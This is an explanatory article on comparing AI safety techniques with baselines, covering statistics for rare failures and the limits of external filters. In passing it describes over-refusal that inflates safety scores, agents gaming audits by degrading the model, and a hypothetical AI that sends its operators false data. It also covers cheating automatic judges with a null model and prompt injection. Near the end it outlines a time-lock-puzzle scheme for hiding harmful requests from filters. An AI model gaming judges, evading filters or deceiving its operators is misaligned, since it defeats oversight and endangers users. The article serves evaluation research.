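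The judges' possible preference for long answers, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, cannot fully explain the result. Choosing the longest of eight answers helped much less on two of the three sets. On WebGPT, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training with the formula must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty on KL divergence, which discourages large changes to the model, led it to write more descriptive answers instead of repeating itself.

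The scoring models were a large part of the problem. On WebGPT, an ordinary scoring model agreed with human preferences 61.5% of the time. Balancing the training data so that longer answers were no more likely to be preferred reduced agreement to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Another change to the scoring model's training cut the correlation between length and score from 0.72 to 0.35 without reducing accuracy. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in some small scoring models from 2023, but does not establish that RLHF in general teaches models only to write longer answers.

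Test designers have since tried to correct for length and style. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, and now reports a win rate adjusted for length. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed that this correction does not stop deliberate cheating. They entered a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every instruction.

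| Test | Null model | Best verified entry at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench, from 1 to 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The length adjustment raised the null model's score by almost ten points because its text was short. The researchers refined the text on a separate, public set of instructions to show that cheating does not require knowing the test questions.

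However, Zheng and colleagues had designed the winning text to confuse the judge about what it was comparing, and then refined it by automatic search. When they used plain constant texts, including some with praise for their own accuracy, the win rate stayed below 1%. The result is evidence that the judges were easy to manipulate, not that they usually preferred empty answers, and we can infer little from it about the MT-Bench scores of honest systems such as URIAL.

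A null model is still an easy baseline to run for any automatic judge, since a plain one should score close to zero. But a plain null model would not have revealed this weakness, which researchers can find only by attacking the judge or reading some of the winning answers. The risk is greater when training rewards a high score from the judge, because the model could learn to manipulate the judge. Chen and colleagues included such manipulation among the cheating methods that a monitor looked for in their AI agents' work.

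### General capability mistaken for safety

More capable models often do better on safety tests for reasons unrelated to any safety technique. A model with better factual recall will make fewer false statements, for example, and one that interprets instructions more accurately will break fewer rules. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety and capability scores across many models and found that many safety benchmarks closely track general capability. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

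To avoid this mistake, researchers can use capability as a baseline. Suppose three models without a new technique score 50, 60 and 70 on a test of general ability, and 55, 65 and 75 on a test of safety. A fourth model, which uses the technique, scores 75 on ability and 81 on safety. It beats the best of the other three by six points on safety. But those three each score five points higher on safety than on ability, so we would expect a model with an ability score of 75 to score 80 on safety without the technique. The technique may therefore have added only one point, and with so few models, even that might be due to chance.

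A safety test whose scores rise with capability can still measure something valuable, since users benefit from fewer false statements whatever the cause. The correlation matters when someone claims that a particular technique produced the improvement. The best check is to train the same model with and without the technique, but outsiders comparing finished products usually can't do that.

Losing capability can also make a model look safer. Chen and colleagues point out that a judge will rate a model as harmless if it produces only babble, because there is nothing to object to. In one experiment, their agents spent a week training Qwen2.5-72B to do better on an automated audit of ten kinds of misbehaviour. The best method they accepted scored 38.7. Four others scored higher, between 43.3 and 54.4, but all four had made the model worse at grade-school arithmetic and more likely to refuse harmless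 requests. Without checks against the original model, the researchers would have chosen one of these four as the best.

### Complexity mistaken for progress

Chen and colleagues could also check whether more complicated methods work better. Their agents described each training method in a short paper, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the method's complexity from 1 to 100. A method with a single standard training step scored at most 15, and one with six or more interacting parts scored above 80.

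Complexity and scores both rose over time for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents were also learning from earlier results, so plotting scores against complexity would make complexity look helpful even if the learning caused the improvement. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the correlation weakened or reversed. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

| Method | Stage | Complexity | Score |
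|---|---|---|---|
| A | Early | 20 | 12 |
| B | Early | 30 | 10 |
| C | Late | 60 | 32 |
| D | Late | 70 | 30 |

Across all four methods, the more complex ones score higher, but within each stage the simpler method scores higher. The late methods may be better because the agents had discovered which ideas worked, while the extra parts accumulated along the way.

An added component can still be useful. In an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, Chen and colleagues limited what the agents could do. When the agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning, with any data they could construct, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score. Allowing one more component, which keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the agents reached 26.4%. That one component therefore accounted for about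 two thirds of the improvement from 4.5% to 26.4%, although each figure comes from only one run.

A mid-ranked method can also be an informative baseline. The table shows how methods from different points in the ranking scored on a separate audit that the agents had not optimised for. Lower scores mean less misbehaviour.

| Method | Deception | Following planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
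| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Both winning methods are clearly better than the untrained model, but they improve little or not at all on a method from the middle of the ranking. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two kinds of misbehaviour, so it remains unclear whether progress levels off. A developer could still save a lot of effort by checking whether a mid-ranked method is good enough.

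### An uneven contest with human researchers

The comparison between these agents and 28 human researchers is the study's most newsworthy result and the easiest to misread. Unlike the agents, the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. They also proposed 30 ideas for seven kinds of misbehaviour, or about four for each, compared with roughly 150 from the agents.

The agents had so many more ideas than the humans that they would almost certainly win even if their ideas were no better. If humans and agents were equally good and every idea were an independent draw from the same range of quality, the best of the 154 ideas would come from the agents 97% of the time, and the agents would win on all seven kinds of misbehaviour about 83% of the time. This calculation is rough because the agents' ideas were not independent, but it shows that the agents' actual win on all seven is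 weak evidence about the quality of a typical idea.

The scoring system also put anyone with only one attempt at a disadvantage, because an idea scored zero if it failed to improve even one safety test or if it reduced general ability. On three of the seven kinds of misbehaviour, no human idea that passed the ability checks scored above zero. An agent that scored zero could find the cause and try again, whereas one person who proposed an idea described its settings as "starting values to tune" but never had the chance to tune them.

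Other results from the study suggest that revision mattered more than the original idea. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both trained the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure to lie. Agents also did about as well in 30 runs that started from human ideas as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. The agents were free to abandon the human ideas, so the experiment does not isolate the value of those ideas, but it gives no sign that they hurt performance.

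To compare fairly how well the two groups develop methods, the researchers would have to let people revise theirs over a similar number of scored attempts. To compare the groups' initial ideas, they would have to judge the agents on proposals made before seeing any scores. Chen and colleagues instead present their result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. That conclusion is well supported, and it holds even if the agents aren't better researchers than people.

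Small differences in wording can hide these limits. The paper's summary describes the human methods as "one-shot", meaning nobody could revise them. The summary of the version on Anthropic's website (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*) leaves out that word, although the main text explains the restriction. Someone who read only the website summary would learn that experienced researchers had up to eight hours and lost, but not that they couldn't revise their methods.

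### Baselines tuned to the test

Researchers trying to avoid a weak baseline can make the opposite mistake and fit the baseline so closely to the test that nothing can beat it. The name search on TOFU came close to this, scoring almost perfectly because nearly every question named an author.

Chen and colleagues measured how much worse such a method can do on other tests. They had a team of agents work on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or other material it processes, but scored the team on only one test. The highest-scoring method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. On two other prompt injection tests, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative result means it did worse than no training.

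Suppose a researcher used this method as the baseline for a new technique that closes 40% of the gap on each of the three tests. If the researcher ran only the first test, the new technique would appear much worse than the baseline. Averaged over all three tests, the baseline would close about 20% of the gap, or about half as much as the new technique.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger experiment with three tests of how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safety training. Each of three teams improved its score on its own test, but its winning method made almost no difference on average to scores on the tests the team had not seen. The methods also raised scores by refusing more often. On HarmBench, one of the three tests, methods that failed a check for needless refusals closed 80.1% of the gap on average, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. The experiment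 studied new techniques rather than baselines, but a researcher who tuned a baseline prompt or filter on a single test could run into the same problem.

Tuning a baseline is fair, for example by improving a prompt on a separate set of examples or carefully choosing a filter's threshold. But the comparison becomes misleading when the tuning relies on features of the test that real users won't reproduce. A test that nobody used to tune either the baseline or the alignment technique can distinguish a strong baseline from an overfitted one.

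### Equally determined attackers

Safety comparisons can also mislead if testers search for failures in one system and then try the same attacks on another, because this favours the second system. Nate Thomas made this point after GPT-3 recognised the exploding-eyes example that had fooled Redwood's classifier.

In the next table, which uses invented figures, one team of testers develops 100 attacks against a filter and another team develops 100 against a new training method. Each team then tries its attacks on both systems.

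| Attacks developed against | Successes against the filter | Successes against the new method |
|---|---|---|
| The filter | 60 | 20 |
| The new method | 15 | 70 |

A researcher who used only the first set of attacks would report that the new method cuts successful attacks by two thirds, while one who used only the second would find it nearly five times worse than the filter. The fairest comparison uses the results when each system faces attacks designed for it, which are 60 and 70. Both attacking teams also need similar skill, time and information, since a tired or inexperienced team can make any system look safe. The chatbot defence that leaked almost nothing after 25 rounds and nearly everything after 277 shows how much a longer search can matter.

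Such tests are expensive, and they measure something different from tests with a fixed set of attacks. If most misuse comes from people who copy prompts from the internet, a fixed set of those prompts may predict everyday failures better. Pratap and colleagues took this approach, with attackers who did not know which defence they faced. They argue that good performance against more sophisticated attacks does not excuse a defence that fails against prompts already in circulation. But success against those prompts does not show that a defence can withstand someone who studies it, so a developer who expects determined attackers has to test both the defence and its baseline against them.

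## How should a comparison with a baseline be measured and reported?

A comparison can't settle much if the test is too small, even with a strong baseline and equally determined attackers. The size needed depends mainly on how rare the failures are.

### When a test finds no failures

A system that passes every trial in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound for large n is:

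upper bound ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that medical researchers recommend such bounds for complications that have not yet occurred. To show that a system fails less than once in 100,000 outputs, a developer needs about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. Redwood's test was too small to show this. Even if the first classifier had missed nothing, the roughly 72,700 snippets it accepted would have given an upper bound of about 4 in 100,000.

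Most public safety tests are far smaller. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), zero failures on 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT 73% of the time.

The usual formula for error bars is unreliable when failures are rare. It extends the interval 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed failure rate p, where the standard error for n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n). With no failures, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width, even though the test can't prove that the system never fails. With one failure in 50 trials, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, although a rate can't be negative. An exact calculation gives 0.05% to 10.6%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT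 in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, warn against using the formula on small tests for this reason. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.

Redwood's interval of 0 to 7 in 100,000 has a related weakness. Ziegler and colleagues calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the original data. The data contain only two failures, and about 14% of the new samples contain neither, so the interval starts at zero even though the filter failed twice. An exact interval for two failures in 72,700, ignoring the weights, is 0.3 to 9.9 in 100,000.

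### Attacks that learn from each other

The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, whatever happened in the others. An attacker who reads each reply before writing the next message violates this assumption, because later attempts build on earlier ones. A thousand variations on one trick are not independent trials either, because a system that resists one variation will probably resist most of the others.

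Suppose 100 people each make 100 attempts to break a filter, and every attempt fails. One person's attempts are not independent of each other, but the people are independent if they don't share ideas. In that case, the defensible upper bound is 3 divided by 100 people, or 3%, rather than 3 divided by 10,000 attempts, or 0.03%. The 3% bound applies to the share of similar attackers who would succeed within 100 attempts. Someone who made 1,000 attempts might be more likely to succeed.

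Companies also count attempts in different ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports of zero or near-zero results. The OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the success rate would be 1% for single attempts, 4.9% for at least one success in five attempts and 26% for at least one in 30. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are unsound because the rates measure different things.

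A failure rate reported as "0%" is hard to interpret without the sample size. It could mean no failures in 50 trials, which gives an upper bound of about 6% on the true failure rate, or it could mean four failures in 1,000, rounded down.

### Telling two rare failure rates apart

A comparison of two systems usually needs more data than a test of one. Researchers typically plan for 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. For two systems with failure rates p₁ and p₂, tested on separate outputs, the number of outputs needed from each is:

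n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. Redwood estimated failure rates of 3.0 in 100,000 for its first classifier and 2.2 in 100,000 for its last. For these rates:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85
- sum in the square brackets ≈ 0.000052
- squared difference = 0.000008² = 0.000000000064
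- n ≈ 7.85 × 0.000052 / 0.000000000064 ≈ 6.4 million

Each system would have to produce about 6.4 million outputs, with about 190 failures from one system and 140 from the other. Redwood had two failures from each. Labeling every output once, at ten cents a label, would cost about $1.3 million.

The next table shows how the sample size grows as failures become rarer, if one system always fails a third less often than the other.

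| Failure rates | Outputs needed from each system |
|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 290 |
| 3% and 2% | 3,800 |
| 0.3% and 0.2% | 39,000 |
| 3 and 2 in 100,000 | 3.9 million |

A harder test, on which both systems fail more often, can reveal a difference between them with a fraction of the test cases. But the system that does better on the harder test may not do better in ordinary use.

### Testing both systems on the same prompts

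Researchers can often reduce the sample size by giving both systems the same prompts and analysing the difference on each one. Some prompts are hard for every system, and pairing removes much of the variation they cause. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions with a paired analysis and about 1,450 without one.

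When each answer either passes or fails, only the prompts on which the systems disagree affect the difference. If b is the number where only the first system fails and c the number where only the second fails, then:

- difference in failure rates = (b − c) / n
- standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

Redwood's classifiers all judged the same snippets, so this analysis applies to them. The first and last classifiers both missed the snippet about a "past life". The first also missed one about a character who had died, and the last missed one about a man who "didn't look so good", who may have been injured, ill or drunk. Each missed one snippet that the other caught, so b and c are both 1 and the difference in misses is zero. The gap between 3.0 and 2.2 comes entirely from the weights Redwood used to correct for differences between prompts.

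Related prompts cause the opposite problem by making a test look more precise than it is. MGSM, for example, asks the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. A model that can't answer a question in French will often fail in German too. When Miller treated the translations of each question as a cluster, the standard error was 1.9 times as large as in the ordinary calculation. The 2,500 questions therefore carried about as much information as 700 unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

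Safety tests often contain clusters of related prompts, such as ten rewordings of one harmful request or hundreds of prompts from one attack program. *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 40 methods of attacking language models. Its protocol does not allow thousands of generated prompts to be treated as independent attack methods, so the relevant sample size for estimating how well a detector would handle a new method is 40.

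### Repeated answers, training runs and judges

The same model can score differently on the same questions because it picks its words partly at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Asking each question several times reduces only prediction noise. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero just to make the answers repeatable, because this changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

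Measuring how much a result depends on a particular training run takes repeated runs, not just more test questions. Suppose researchers train a model five times, changing only the random starting point, and its safety scores are 84%, 86%, 88%, 91% and 91%. With 10,000 unrelated questions, the error bar on one run is less than one point either way, but the 95% interval for the method's average score across the five runs is about 84% to 92%. A filter with a trained classifier needs repeated runs too. A prompt requires no training, but researchers can try several wordings to see how much the score depends on the wording.

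Automatic judges add errors that don't shrink as the test grows. If a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 2% of harmless ones, a system with a true failure rate of 1% will appear to fail 2.9% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.5% will appear to fail 2.4% of the time. The second system fails half as often, but its measured failure rate is only about 15% lower. People can correct for this by checking a random sample of answers, including some that the judge passed. For claims that depend on a judge's reading of the text, Guo and colleagues call for two independent judges and a human audit by people who don't know which system they are assessing. They also want researchers to report how the results change if ambiguous cases count as failures.

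Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggest using statistical models to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores and how difficult each question is. These models are most useful when a test has several sources of variation, but they require more assumptions than a paired difference.

### Choosing settings before the final test

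A test no longer gives a fair estimate of a system's performance once someone has used it to choose the system's settings. Suppose engineers set a filter's threshold just low enough to reject all 500 harmful outputs in a test. The filter's false negative rate on that test is zero because they chose the threshold that way. A new harmful output has a 1 in 501 chance of scoring lower than all 500 and getting through, so the expected false negative rate on new outputs is about 0.2%.

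Choosing the best of several prompts by their test scores inflates the baseline's score, just as reporting the best of 150 methods can inflate a technique's. An alignment technique tested only once would then have to beat a baseline that looks better than it is. If researchers instead tune the technique on the test, the technique gets the unfair advantage.

To avoid this, researchers should divide the data before they start, use one part to choose settings for both systems, then fix the settings and run the final test once. Guo and colleagues set their thresholds on separate data and fix the models, attack budgets, scoring rules and analysis plan in advance. Under their protocol, researchers may correct a mistake later, but must record the change and discard any final results it affects.

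A threshold may also stop working when the model changes. Guo and colleagues built MechAudit, which detects attacks from a model's activations. With thresholds set separately for each model, it caught 78.1% of attacks from categories absent from its training data. When they applied thresholds from other models to a new one, it caught 5.0%. A developer who replaces the model behind a filter may therefore have to retune the filter before making any comparison.

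### A worked comparison

Suppose the health chatbot's engineers are deciding whether to fine-tune their model or put a filter around it. All figures in this example are invented.

The engineers first define the target as the share of risky questions that get a dangerous answer. Two physicians judge each answer without knowing which system wrote it, and a third decides when they disagree. Fine-tuning costs much more than the filter, so the engineers decide in advance that it is worthwhile only if it lowers this share by at least two percentage points.

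Next the engineers match the two systems on usefulness. The fine-tuned model refuses 2.0% of the harmless questions in a set reserved for tuning. The engineers adjust the filter's threshold until the filtered chatbot also refuses 2.0% of them, counting both the filter's blocks and the model's own refusals. After that, they make no further changes to either system.

From the tuning data, the engineers expect the filtered chatbot to fail on about 6% of risky questions. If the fine-tuned model fails on 4%, and both systems fail on the same 2%, only the filtered chatbot fails on another 4% and only the fine-tuned model on another 2%. The systems then disagree on 6% of the questions, so a paired test needs about 7.85 × 0.06 / 0.02², or 1,180 questions. An unpaired test would need about 1,860 for each system. The engineers collect 1,200 new risky questions and 3,000 harmless ones. The risky questions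 cover different topics so that they don't form clusters.

| Measure | Filter | Fine-tuned model | Filter minus fine-tuned model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers to 1,200 risky questions | 63 (5.3%) | 57 (4.8%) | 0.5 points (−0.8 to 1.8) |
| Refusals of 3,000 harmless questions | 66 (2.2%) | 60 (2.0%) | 0.2 points (−0.4 to 0.8) |
| One-off cost | $3,000 | $60,000 | |
| Added cost per answer | $0.0005 | none | |
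| Added delay per answer | 70 milliseconds | none | |

Both systems gave dangerous answers to 27 of the risky questions. The filtered chatbot alone failed on another 36, and the fine-tuned model alone failed on another 30. The difference in failure rates is 6/1,200, or 0.5 points, with a standard error of √66/1,200, or 0.68 points. The 95% interval extends 1.3 points on either side. Over-refusal was similar, so the thresholds chosen on the tuning data still worked on the test questions. Readers also compared 500 pairs of answers to ordinary questions and preferred the fine-tuned model's answer 49% of the time, with an interval of 45% to 53%.

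The engineers then repeat the fine-tuning four times. The five models give dangerous answers to between 4.2% and 5.9% of the risky questions, averaging 5.1%. The first model's small lead over the filter may therefore be partly luck. Fine-tuning would pay for itself after 114 million answers, which would take almost five years at two million answers a month. The company would probably have replaced the model by then.

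The data support this sentence:

> On 1,200 risky questions, the fine-tuned model's rate of dangerous answers was 0.5 percentage points lower than that of a filter with a similar over-refusal rate. The 95% interval runs from 1.8 points lower to 0.8 points higher, so the model is unlikely to provide the two-point improvement that would justify its cost.

The engineers could truthfully report that the fine-tuned model gave nearly 10% fewer dangerous answers than the filter (57 instead of 63), but this would mislead readers into thinking the engineers had found an improvement. Reporting that the two systems are equally safe would be just as wrong, because the interval allows a difference of more than one percentage point in favour of fine-tuning. Neither result shows how well the systems would withstand someone trying to break them.

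### What to include in a report

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice asking for comments on a draft guide to testing language models, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible tests are only beginning to emerge. For comparisons with a baseline, the most useful thing to publish is often the baseline itself, meaning the full text of a prompt, or a filter's classifier and exact threshold, along with the model version and generation settings. One prompt can do much better than another, so readers learn almost nothing from a report that prompting was also tried.

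The report should also state how much effort went into each system, including the number of prompts or settings the researchers tried, the hours they spent and the data they used. It should give the compute used for training and for each answer, and how long the user waits. Guo and colleagues require every baseline to have the same data split as the new method and all the information its published design allows. They also require researchers to distinguish their own adaptation of a method from the official version, because the adaptation may be the cause of a poor result.

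For a system with an adjustable threshold, researchers should publish the full trade-off curve so that readers can compare systems at the false positive rate they care about. They should report the sample size and an uncertainty interval with every result. Miller recommends reporting the paired difference between two models, with its standard error and the correlation between their scores. If the individual results are public, readers can check for clusters and recalculate the intervals.

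Researchers should report the results where the baseline won as prominently as the others. Guo and colleagues compared MechAudit with a simple classifier that uses only words and short sequences of letters. On attack methods absent from the training data, the classifier caught 92.7% of attacks and MechAudit caught 81.1%, both with false positive rates of about 0.7%. But the classifier caught none of the attacks from one method, while MechAudit caught at least 50.4% for every method. Guo and colleagues argue that the worst case matters more because attackers can choose their method.

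That is a reasonable argument, but the paper's summary reports only MechAudit's advantage in the worst case and omits that the simple classifier caught more attacks overall. The paper's protocol lists detection at a 1% false positive rate as a primary measure, and the simple classifier did better on it. The 50.4% figure is also an average across five models, and on one of them MechAudit caught none of the attacks made with one method. The full results, which the paper includes, show all of this.

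*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar rules for research on the internal workings of models. It asks researchers to test methods on random or complete sets of data instead of favourable examples, report negative cases, and run each method on a null baseline, such as a model with random weights. The null baseline serves the same purpose as the random autoencoder features that Korznikov and colleagues tested. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues recommend keeping such rules to a minimum and warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

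Lan and colleagues also propose an online platform where researchers could add corrections, failed replications and small new results after a paper appears. They have not yet recruited users, so it is unknown whether enough people would contribute. But baselines would suit this kind of continuing review. If a report includes the prompt, the test questions and the individual results, anyone who thinks of a better prompt can test it in an afternoon and see whether the technique still outperforms the baseline.

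## What can a simple baseline not show about more capable systems?

A filter that matches fine-tuning on today's chatbot could do much worse on a future model. That model might cause kinds of harm that today's models cannot, and the people checking its answers might not recognise those harms. Researchers disagree about how much we can learn about such a model from present results.

### The case for starting simple

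In a 2023 online discussion, one participant argued that alignment researchers tend to overcomplicate their work, partly because many once believed that progress required genius. As evidence, the participant listed simple methods that had gone further than expected. One finds a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. It needs no labels because it looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 100%, with neither close to 50%. Another detects lies by applying logistic regression to a model's answers to further questions. The list also included RLHF, which is not a simple procedure but largely stopped models from taking instructions too literally, a problem many had expected to be hard.

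These successes are a good reason not to dismiss a method for being simple. They are weaker evidence that simple methods usually work, because the list leaves out the ones that failed. Its author thought all the listed methods were still far from sufficient, and valued them partly because a baseline helps researchers find the problems that remain.

In *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, Roger Dearnaley proposes training a model entirely on synthetic text in which AI characters always act for the good of humanity. (AGI is AI at roughly human level, and ASI is AI far beyond it.) He argues that anyone with a more complicated plan should probably be able to explain why this one would fail or fall short.

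Dearnaley applies the same standard to his own plan. In its simplest version, every character in the text, including the humans, would be selfless. He rejects that version because the model would never learn what real people are like. He would instead use tags to separate the AI characters' words from those of ordinary, sometimes selfish humans, and would keep the model in the AI role when people use it. But he offers the plan only as something to try, and his demand is more persuasive when the simple approach is a prompt or a filter that researchers can already test.

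### How much a success today should change anyone's mind

Some optimists expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* replies that pessimists also expected people to succeed in controlling systems less capable than themselves, so that success is little evidence about whether they can control superhuman ones.

Suppose, for example, that optimists give a simple method a 95% chance of working on today's models, and pessimists give it 90%. Someone who thinks the two views are equally likely, and then sees the method work, should raise their confidence in the optimists only from 50% to 51%. If the method failed, their confidence should fall to 33%. Researchers can therefore sometimes learn more about future systems from a simple baseline's failures than from its successes.

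*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a position between the two. Image classifiers make some mistakes no person would, but can still be reliable enough to use, even on images unlike their training data. More powerful AI systems with motives very different from ours might also behave well in new situations, but the essay calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on this with AI smarter than people.

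### Getting only what people can measure

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for practising alignment on existing models in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). GPT-3 was trained on a lot of text about illness and might have been able to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. Cotra wanted researchers to find ways to get its best advice, even when the people training it had less medical knowledge than the model could draw on. She hoped this would build practical skill and perhaps lead to a long-term solution. She also regarded such work as a baseline for other research plans, and suggested that people who thought they had a better idea try it for a couple of years and return to the baseline if it went badly.

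Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft. Yudkowsky objected to treating the model as a black box. He said GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it. He had more hope for methods for examining the model's internals than for better feedback on its answers. Hubinger worried that researchers trying to produce good medical advice would spend most of their time on medical details unrelated to alignment. He preferred that they work on getting truthful answers in general.

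Cotra replied that researchers aiming for honesty might correct only mistakes that people could already spot, and so avoid cases where a model knows more than they do. Hubinger said this made him more convinced of her plan, and Yudkowsky was cautiously positive about it compared with most alignment work. Both doubted that success on a practical task would carry over to much more capable models, though neither objected to starting with present-day ones.

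In response to Cotra's essay, a reader raised the broader worry that people get only what they can measure. If human approval is the only test, developers may end up with a model whose answers look good but aren't. The reader compared this to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but doesn't know the law, so a seriously flawed contract may look as good as a sound one.

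Filters have the same weakness, because someone has to recognise harm before a classifier can learn to block it. In the invented example below, the filter blocks exactly the harmful answers that human reviewers recognise.

| | Current model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers that reviewers recognise | 950 | 500 |
| Harmful answers that the filter blocks | 950 | 500 |
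| False negative rate according to reviewers | 0% | 0% |
| True false negative rate | 5% | 50% |

The filter appears perfect in both columns because the same reviewers labeled its training and test data. More labels from them would not reveal the problem. Researchers could instead test the filter on answers they already know are harmful, such as a business plan in which an expert has hidden a serious flaw.

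### Failures of competence and failures of intent

When Redwood's classifier misunderstood a story, dmz called it a capability failure, not a failure of "intent alignment", because even a model trying its best might make the same mistake. He therefore thought a better score from a larger model would provide little evidence about alignment.

The catastrophes that most worried the team require skill. For example, an AI might break into the data centre where it runs and send its operators false data so that nothing seems wrong. Only a strong model could do this, and it could also easily refrain. dmz saw this as one of the main reasons for optimism about alignment, provided that training gives the model the right incentives.

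To study such failures, he suggested two changes to the injury task. The rule would cover only injuries that the new text vividly describes, leaving out hints that are easy to misunderstand. The team would also train the generator to avoid writing about injuries, and would no longer treat the classifier as the end product. A very weak generator would then almost never fail, because it could describe an injury only by chance. A model that did fail must have learned something about how people describe injuries, so it should also be able to learn to avoid them. dmz was unsure whether the redesign would work this neatly. It would have meant starting almost from scratch, and the team did not pursue it.

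The redesign would also have made the filter a stronger baseline, because a vivid injury is easier to detect than a hint of one. A commenter on the post suggested training a generator to avoid violence and measuring it alone and with the classifier. That comparison could show whether the training adds anything to the filter.

The supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulated tests are closer to dmz's second kind of failure, since a model needs considerable skill to carry one out. AISI recorded a much higher rate of these attacks for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. A baseline's failure rate on tasks like this can therefore rise as models improve, whereas misunderstandings should become rarer. If researchers combine both kinds of failure in one score, the score may improve while the more dangerous kind becomes more common.

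### A mathematical limit on external filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no external filter can reliably block harm. An external filter checks a model's prompts or outputs without access to its weights or internal structure.

Their main result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. A well-known design starts with two secret prime numbers, p and q, whose product is n. The puzzle is to find:

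r^(2^t) mod n

Here r is a random number, t sets the difficulty, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Someone who doesn't know p and q has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. The puzzle's creator can take a shortcut by first calculating:

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

The answer is then r^e mod n. For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77 and e is 1,024 mod 60, which is 4. The answer is 2⁴, or 16, and squaring ten times gives the same result. If p and q had hundreds of digits and t were a trillion, the creator would need a few thousand steps and everyone else would need a trillion. Cryptographers assume that no faster method exists, but they have not proved it.

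An attacker can use such a puzzle to smuggle a harmful request past a filter:

1. The attacker encrypts the request with the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request can together look like a string of random digits.
2. The attacker runs an ordinary language model that writes innocent prompts, but replaces the random numbers that choose its words with these digits. If two words are equally likely, for example, a 0 might select one and a 1 the other.
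3. The target model works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter that runs much faster than the target model has no time to solve the puzzle. Without the answer, it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, so it can block the attack only by blocking innocent prompts too. Ball and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that the filter is faster. Developers with a filter as powerful as the model could use it in place of the model, and they would also have to align it.

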